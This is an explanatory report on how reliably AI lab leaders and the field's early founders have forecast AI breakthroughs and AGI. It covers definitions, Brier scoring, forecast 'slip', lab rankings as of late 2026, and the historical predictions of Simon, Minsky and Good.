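# Leading AI organisations and their heads as forecasters of AI breakthroughs

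## What is being forecast, who forecasts it, and how a forecast is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies have made it their stated goal, and their heads often say in public when they expect to reach it. These leaders have seen work that outsiders have not, but they also have money and their reputations at stake. One way to judge how much weight their forecasts deserve is to check how earlier ones turned out. This takes care, because speakers mean different things by AGI and most of the dates they have named are still in the future.

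An AI lab is an organisation that trains its own large AI models. It may be a company, part of a company or a non-profit. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. A breakthrough is an advance that can be dated and that changes what AI systems can do. The term covers events as different to forecast as a program's victory over a Go champion and the arrival of AGI.

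### Capabilities with a test, and AGI

Anyone can check a forecast of when a machine will beat a Go champion, because a match ends on a known day with a known winner. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the program that did it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed a scheme that grades AI systems by performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that AlphaGo ranks as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in this scheme because it plays at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, in a single domain.

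No agreed event marks the arrival of AGI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, traces one early definition to 1997 writing on international security. That definition covered systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". DeepMind's scheme rates a general system "Competent" once it reaches the level of the median skilled adult across most tasks, and has three higher grades. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors, adapts human psychometric tests to assess whether a system matches a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps.

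Surveys of researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This is a higher bar than the one in OpenAI's Charter, because machines must be better at every task, not just most work, and must also be cheaper.

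The wording of a question greatly affects even experts' forecasts. Grace and colleagues also asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the forecasts for tasks and occupations should be close, yet respondents put them about seventy years apart. The researchers call this gap surprising and cannot explain it. An older survey used the name HLMI for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard to meet.

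Whether a forecast of AGI counts as correct depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Gary Marcus, a researcher and prominent critic of such claims, estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports. A 2023 forecast that AGI would arrive by September 2026 would have been right almost to the month by Brockman's reckoning, but wrong by Marcus's criteria, under which AGI has not yet arrived.

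OpenAI has not settled the matter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly described AGI as "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to score when the term is defined this loosely.

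A forecast tied to a clear test can still be disputed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" is therefore right or wrong depending on the set-up, though the forecaster could have fixed this by specifying which one counts. A forecast of AGI has no such simple fix, and ARC Prize has said of the 99.9% score that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.

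Forecasting sites still try to define AGI, because their questions need answers that a moderator can verify. Metaculus, where members of the public post and update probabilities, defines it as a single software system that meets a list of criteria, including passing a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell them apart. People therefore end up forecasting when a system will meet the list, rather than AGI itself. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, finds the list too strict because it requires robotic skills, which lag behind, and too lax because it omits long independent projects and original scientific insight. A system could therefore pass without being able to do most remote jobs. Broader sets of tests may help in time, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) judges that existing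 ones neither cover the breadth of human cognition nor compare machines with people robustly.

The word "arrives" is also ambiguous. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three moments: a capable system exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and the economy measurably changes. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers then checked it.

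### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders are the founders, chief executives and chief scientists who speak publicly for AI labs. They know the most about the next generation of models, and much of the evidence on how far AI already speeds up AI research stays inside their companies. But their forecasts are likely to be biased towards early dates, because a person who thought AGI was fifty years off would be unlikely to found a company to build it, and because predicting an early date helps to raise money. 80,000 Hours lists both problems but does not dismiss the group, arguing that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

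Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the labs' enormous spending as separate evidence that their leaders are right. They point out that the firms that invest most are often the ones that name the earliest dates, so the spending and the forecasts may rest on the same belief. A firm may also spend because it fears that a rival will get there first. However, a leader who directs billions of dollars towards a goal is partly announcing a plan when naming a date. Gordon Moore said something similar of his own law about computer chips, which became close to self-fulfilling once the whole industry worked to keep up with it.

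AI researchers at large are the people who publish in the field, whether or not they work for a lab. They understand the technology and, as a group, have less at stake in an early date. But Grace and colleagues describe their survey respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". A researcher can publish for years on one family of algorithms without having to think about how fast the whole field is moving.

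Practised forecasters include regular users of sites such as Metaculus, and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. They are used to putting numbers on uncertain events and revising those numbers. They often know less about AI, and skill at questions that resolve within a year or so may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Metaculus users probably know more about AI than most, but 80,000 Hours suspects that this is because the subject attracts people who already expect a lot from it.

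Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for giving more weight to either knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting when judging forecasts about AGI.

### Dates, probabilities and medians

"AGI will arrive in 2028" is a point date, which leaves out how sure the speaker is. "There is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028" is a probability by a date. A forecaster's median year is the year by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened, so someone whose median is 2035 thinks it as likely as not that AGI will come after 2035, or never.

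A median leaves out much of a forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2040, while another gives it 35% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 60% by 2060. Both have a median of 2035, but they disagree sharply about whether to prepare for 2030 and whether AGI might fail to appear in their lifetimes.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is this within 20 years?"), and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years ("when would you put it at 50%?"). The 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. The researchers do not know which method is more accurate and weight the two equally. They fit a curve through each person's three answers and average the curves. The survey's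 headline year is when the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the year the middle respondent would have named.

Comparing a company leader's remark with a survey result is therefore risky. "We could have AGI in two years" might mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance, whereas a survey median means a 50% chance.

### The Brier score

Once a deadline has passed or the event has happened, the forecast has resolved and a scorer can mark it. The usual mark for a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

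Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance that a machine will win a certain mathematics contest this year, and Ben gives 20%. If the machine wins, Anna scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it loses, the two scores are swapped. Anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful score to beat.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters who care about their score a reason to announce what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the forecaster's expected score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what the forecaster announces, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Announcing a chance higher or lower than *q* therefore makes the expected score worse.

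One score tells us little about a person. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, so Anna's number would have been just as sound if the event had not happened. It takes many resolved forecasts to separate skill from luck, and few company leaders have made many that were precise enough to score. When a leader gives a date without a probability, the score depends on how the date is read. Suppose a leader says "AGI by 2025" and it does not come. The forecast scores 1, the worst possible mark, if it is read as a certainty, and 0.25 if 2025 is read as a median year. "Could come by 2025" cannot be scored until somebody supplies a probability.

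### Forecasts that have not resolved

Most forecasts of AGI cannot be scored yet, because AGI has not arrived by any agreed definition and the forecast dates have not passed. Scoring only the forecasts whose deadlines have passed would select those that predicted early dates.

Before a one-off event happens, a forecast date can be proved too early but not too late. A tally of expired dates will therefore show only forecasts that were too early, even if most of the forecasters were far too cautious. For example, five people in 2015 might forecast a breakthrough for 2020, 2025, 2035, 2045 and 2060, and it might eventually come in 2037. Their average guess would be exactly 2037, so as a group they would lean neither early nor late. But a reviewer at the end of 2026 could mark only the 2020 and 2025 forecasts, both of which were too early, and might conclude that people in this field always expect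 things too soon.

Asking everyone about the same deadline only partly helps. Suppose a company leader had given a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and a professor had given 5%. Under a definition of AGI that had not been met by then, the leader scores 0.36 and the professor 0.0025, so the professor's forecast was better for that deadline. But someone who thinks AGI is impossible and says 0% every year would have done better still, and would keep a perfect score until the year AGI arrives.

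This especially affects company leaders, who tend to name earlier dates than the other groups, so more of their dates have already passed. A leader who has missed several dates deserves less trust on the next. But having more known misses does not by itself make leaders worse forecasters than researchers whose dates nobody can check before 2047. Narrower breakthroughs allow a fairer comparison, because many have already happened, and some forecasts of them are known to have been too early and others too late. 80,000 Hours notes, for instance, that researchers as a whole have tended to expect AI to manage particular tasks later than it did.

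### Slip

A forecast that has not resolved can still be checked against the same person's later statements. Suppose that somebody says at time t1 that an event will come at T1, and says at a later time t2 that it will come at T2. Then

slip = (T2 − T1) / (t2 − t1)

If a lab's chief executive says in January 2020 that AGI will come in January 2030, and in January 2024 that it will come in January 2032, the slip is 2 / 4 = 0.5, because the forecast date moved two years later over four years. The expected wait shrank by only two years in that time. If the slip stayed at 0.5, the ten-year wait forecast in 2020 would last 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 years. A slip of 0 means the date has not changed, a slip of 1 means the event stays equally far off as time passes, and a negative slip means the speaker has moved the date closer.

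A high slip looks worse for a forecaster who names a firm date than for one who gives probabilities. Someone who thinks AGI has the same 6.7% chance of arriving in each coming year has a median forecast ten years away. If AGI hasn't arrived after a decade, their median will still be ten years away, which is a slip of 1 even though their view has been consistent.

The figure is also less reliable when the two statements were made close together. If a speaker rounds each date to the nearest year, the change between the two dates can be off by as much as a year, which means an error of up to 1 in a slip measured over twelve months but only 0.2 in one measured over five years. Both statements must also be about the same thing, and a leader who says "AGI" in one interview and "powerful AI" in the next may have changed the target as well as the date.

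## Which organisations and people lead AI development

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are competing for first place at the start of December 2026. Which one is ahead depends on the ranking. In November, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index, which combines test scores, while Google led Arena, where the public votes for the answers they prefer. Meta and xAI are the other large American contenders, and the best Chinese labs are some months behind.

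### The main labs and who runs them

Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. In November Pachocki published some of the company's internal training curves and asked other labs to adopt a common measure of how well their models predict text, according to Elbadil's Arabic news report *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026). OpenAI's newest flagship is GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

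Dario Amodei, who had directed research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. He is its chief executive, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It also offers organisations it has vetted the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.2. The release date comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which is based on the companies' own announcements.

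Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, still work at Google DeepMind, where Hassabis is chief executive. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within nine days in November, after releasing Gemini 4 Argon earlier in the autumn. Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and is responsible for the Muse models. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. Artificial Analysis now lists the company as SpaceXAI.

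Companies release new models so often that any ranking is soon out of date. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 12 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year. OpenAI released 14 of the 44, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7.

The best-known Chinese lab is DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng set up with money from his hedge fund. Yang Zhilin's Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Alibaba has its Qwen series, and the phone maker Xiaomi has MiMo. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. But Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is not open-weight and is available only through Alibaba's own service.

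Mistral, in Paris, is the main European lab. Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, founded it in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. Mistral has no model near the top of the rankings below.

### What the rankings measure

Comparing models is harder than it sounds, because they have often taken different tests, and a test on which every new model scores 99% no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by estimating several things at once: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope a, the model's expected score is an S-shaped function of the gap between them:

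expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty D = 150 and slope a = 0.2, models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score about 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A model at 180 should score 99.8%, so close to the score of the model at 170 that Epoch would need results from a harder test to distinguish them. The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the recorded scores. This puts two models with no test in common on the same scale, provided that other models have taken both sets of tests.

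The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on more than 50 benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, and old scores can shift a little when new results come in. The index also has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it uses. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

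Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, chooses the weights in its index itself. Version 5, launched on 27 October, gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. The largest coding test, for example, measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. About 60% of the index now comes from private tests or tests with held-out answers, which are harder for developers to train towards. But changing the weights or tests can reorder the labs even when no model has changed.

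On Arena, users compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Google had the top three models, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth and Anthropic had the next six, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI had none in the top ten. The margins were small. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. On the usual Elo scale, a 24-point gap means that the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the votes between the two. Fable 5.2 also had the same rating as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Arena therefore seems a poor guide to which lab has the most capable models, though it may be a good guide to which answers people like. Those preferences also vary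 by task. On Arena's separate list for building web pages, Fable 5.2 was first, Carbon fourth and GPT-6.2 Astra fifth.

The table shows how far three rankings differ on the main labs.

| Lab | Highest ECI score listed by Epoch AI, June 2026 | Order of labs at Artificial Analysis, 4 September | Best model's place on Arena, 16–22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 2 | below 10 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 1 | 5 |
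| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 7 | 1 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | below 7 | 26 |
| Zhipu | 152.7 | 6 | 30 |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | below 7 | not listed |
| xAI | 148.9 | 4 | below 10 |

The columns are months apart, so some of the disagreement reflects real change. Google came seventh in early September, when it had only older models. By the second week of November its Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index, until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. The best score on 27 October had been 58. A few days later Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra second. But timing does not explain all of the disagreement, since OpenAI was second on one list and outside the top ten on another in the same month.

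Ranking developers by computing power gives yet another order. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with an ECI score of 147.1, and GPT-5 came out a month later with 150.0. DeepSeek's V4 Pro reached 149.7 in April 2026 with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated computation, partly because later developers can use better methods. Epoch marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and lists none for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Computing power probably matters a lot for what a lab can attempt, but outsiders cannot measure it well enough to rank the current leaders.

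### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 successive leading models from then until June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

Epoch treats any increase, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range on each score was more than ten points wide. If Epoch counted only statistically significant changes, several of the leads would be longer. The count also uses today's estimates of past scores, which may differ from what people could see at the time.

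The 17 leaders are models, and a new leader often comes from the same lab as the model it replaces. The release dates and scores in Epoch's table show that OpenAI led from mid-April to mid-November 2025 with four successive models (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro). Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days. OpenAI retook first place on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro and still held it in June 2026. Over about fourteen months, the leading lab changed only twice, although the leading model changed many times. This ranking excludes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch lists without a score.

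The labs further back are also fairly close. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 8 points on the index. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that topped the index in that period was American by Epoch's count, which treats London-based Google DeepMind as American.

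Artificial Analysis reports that the gap for open-weight models is 12 points on its new index, up from 3. Its best open-weight entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, though Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The move to private tests may account for part of the increase. If the makers of open-weight models do tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, switching to private ones would widen the gap even if the models stayed the same.

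Company leaders see unreleased models before outsiders do, but with leads this short, the heads of rival labs have probably seen similar models. A lab's current lead is therefore little reason to trust its head's forecast over a rival's.

### Who made the earlier breakthroughs

A ranking of current models does not show who will invent the next method. One rough test is to check whether well-known breakthroughs came from the organisation that led just beforehand.

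| Breakthrough | Date | Made by | In front just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, a neural network that classified photographs far better than its rivals | 2012 | University of Toronto | Xerox's European research centre, winner of the same contest in 2011 |
| AlphaGo's win over the Go champion Lee Sedol | March 2016 | DeepMind, by then part of Google | Small teams behind the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen |
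| The transformer, the network design behind most language models | June 2017 | Google | Google, in machine translation |
| GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt | May 2020 | OpenAI | Google and Microsoft, in language models |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | OpenAI | OpenAI and Google |
| o1, which works through a problem at length before answering | September 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic, on the ECI |
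| DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way | January 2025 | DeepSeek | OpenAI, on the ECI |

The transformer is the only clear case of the leading organisation making the next advance. ChatGPT is a partial case, because OpenAI already had some of the best language models but Google had comparable systems it had not released. AlexNet is the clearest counterexample. Two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton, beat groups that had spent years designing image features by hand.

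Whether the leading organisation made the o1 breakthrough depends on how far back one looks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led the ECI for 84 days when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024, so the leader at the time did not make the breakthrough. But OpenAI had led for most of the previous eighteen months. The new reasoning method mattered more than the change of leader. Since then the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning, according to Epoch AI.

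DeepSeek-R1 was important because DeepSeek published both the model and an account of how to train it, which OpenAI had not done for o1. Someone who counts only firsts would leave R1 out, because it never led the index and came four months after o1 had shown that the approach worked.

Google (including DeepMind) and OpenAI made five of the seven advances. An observer in 2016 who expected the next few breakthroughs to come from a handful of well-funded labs would have been mostly right, but would have had trouble saying which lab would make each one, and would have missed DeepSeek, which did not yet exist. Seven cases are too few to support a percentage, and they are on the list because they became famous. The "in front just before" column involves judgement, especially for the years before anyone published a general index.

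An organisation's record is also an imperfect guide to its current leaders, because the people responsible for its past breakthroughs may now work for a competitor. By 2023 all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google, though one, Noam Shazeer, returned the next year. Amodei and Kaplan both worked on GPT-3 before they left OpenAI.

### Leaders outside the largest labs, and leaders chosen by hindsight

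Several of the most influential AI researchers do not run any of the top-ranked labs. Hinton worked at Google for ten years after AlexNet, left in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Yoshua Bengio built up Mila, a large academic institute in Montreal, and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun.

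LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. He left because he thought Meta and its rivals would reach a dead end by concentrating on large language models, and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company is developing "world models", which are meant to represent how the physical world behaves and to plan within it. It raised $1.03 billion in its first large funding round and does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, whose only stated aim is to build safe superintelligence.

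Rankings of released language models give almost no information about labs like LeCun's and Sutskever's. AMI Labs might produce the next important method or nothing at all, and its place on the ECI would be the same in either case until it released a suitable model. The University of Toronto would have been just as easy to overlook in 2011.

We tend to call people leaders because their bets succeeded, which makes it hard to judge how well leaders forecast. If 40 founders each guessed at random which of the next eight years would bring some breakthrough, about five would be right by luck. If investors and journalists then treated those five as the people who predicted the breakthrough, a later study of leading founders would find that all of them had been correct, even though each would have only a one in eight chance of being right on the next such guess.

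Some founders surely understood the technology better than their rivals did, but a record that covers only the best-known companies will make founders look better at forecasting than they were. DeepMind and a Californian company called Vicarious both started in 2010 with the aim of building human-level AI. DeepMind went on to make AlphaGo, and many people are now interested in what Hassabis expected early on. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022, and few people go back to check what its founders expected.

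A fairer test would list the leaders as of the date of each forecast, using only what people knew then, and keep everyone on the list whatever later happened to their labs. The 2012 list would include the computer-vision groups that AlexNet was about to overtake. The 2015 list would include heads of large industrial research labs whose names rarely come up now, and it would treat OpenAI, which started that December, as a newcomer.

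Updating the list can also change how much the leaders seem to agree. In October 2025 any reasonable list would have included LeCun, who ran a research programme at one of the largest labs and doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI. A list of the top labs' leaders in December 2026 does not include him, so the group looks more united about the current approach than it did a year earlier, even if none of the remaining members has changed their mind.

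## 1956 to 2008: forecasts by the founders of the field

The first leaders of AI worked in universities. John McCarthy named the field and later led research at MIT and Stanford. Marvin Minsky worked with him at MIT, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They are the nearest equivalent to today's company leaders because they built some of the most capable programs of their day and needed funders to believe in the work.

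In 1955 McCarthy and Minsky joined Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs in proposing a workshop at Dartmouth College for the following summer. Ten men would spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems (as reprinted in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine), a forecast too vague to score. Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had started work on it the previous autumn. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that McCarthy said fifty years later that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. Luke Muehlhauser looked up the original texts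 of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and found that some of the best-known ones read differently in context.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a speech to operations researchers that he had written with Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
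- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon cited the programs that already existed and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing" as his grounds, though he warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention one program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that composed music, one that played a fair game of checkers and several that knew the rudiments of chess.

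IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, about 30 years after the deadline. One chess expert who had read about Newell and Simon's chess program later recalled laughing at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess", according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. People tend to remember the forecasts they correctly dismissed, but knowing how hard the task was may still have been more useful for judging this forecast than knowing how to program.

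The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996, 29 years after the deadline, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. But a person had thought of the conjecture, and Simon and Newell had said that the computer would discover the theorem as well as prove it. Colton (2007) was still discussing which programs' results could count as discoveries. Whether the music prediction came true, and when, depends on the critic. Simon reported in the speech that a competent judge already found one computer's music aesthetically interesting, and by the 1990s David Cope's programs were producing convincing imitations of classical composers. As for the psychology prediction, psychologists still state most of their theories in words.

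### Simon, Minsky and Good on human-level machines

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when a book reprinted it, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their jobs. Simon reasoned that even if machines could do everything, people would still do the work in which the machines' advantage was smallest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

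But Simon did say that machines would be technically capable of every task by 1980, and they were not.

Minsky was 33 when he said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he went further and wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

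A still bolder forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his and should not count against him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The robot could barely get down a straight corridor, but Darrach credited it with far greater abilities. Minsky later recalled having shared McCarthy's view that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but this is hard to reconcile with what he published in 1967. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981.

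I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, gave several dates. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. If the two descriptions refer to the same event, his forecast moved back 16 years in eight years, a slip of two years per year, and the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

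| Forecast | Date implied | Outcome | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 30 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 | at least 29 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of aesthetic value | 1967 | Critics disagree | no agreed figure |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology as programs | 1967 | Has not happened | at least 59 |
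| Simon, 1960: any work that a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened | at least 46 |
| Good, 1962: machines that design better ones | 1978 | No intelligence explosion of the kind he described | at least 48 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | 1992–1997 | Not by either date | at least 29 |

These errors are so large that disputes over what counts as AGI hardly matter. Even if AGI dates from about September 2026, as Greg Brockman suggested, Minsky's forecast was roughly thirty years too early.

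### Contemporaries who were less sure

Shannon signed the Dartmouth proposal but soon sounded more cautious than his co-authors. In 1961 he argued that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components performed a function together and no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of the neural networks that now do both tasks. Two years later he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two, and that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

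John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was more sceptical. When McCarthy and Minsky pressed him at a 1961 panel to expect more of computers, he asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Pierce admitted he was no expert on computers. Muehlhauser guesses that a careful outsider who spent more than 40 hours on the subject in the 1960s would have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce than with Simon and Minsky, though he acknowledges that it is hard to set hindsight aside.

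McCarthy eventually stopped giving a useful date. In 1977 he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", or between 1982 and 2477. He was honest about not knowing, but almost any outcome would fit that forecast.

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% expected human-level computing systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (percentages are rounded).

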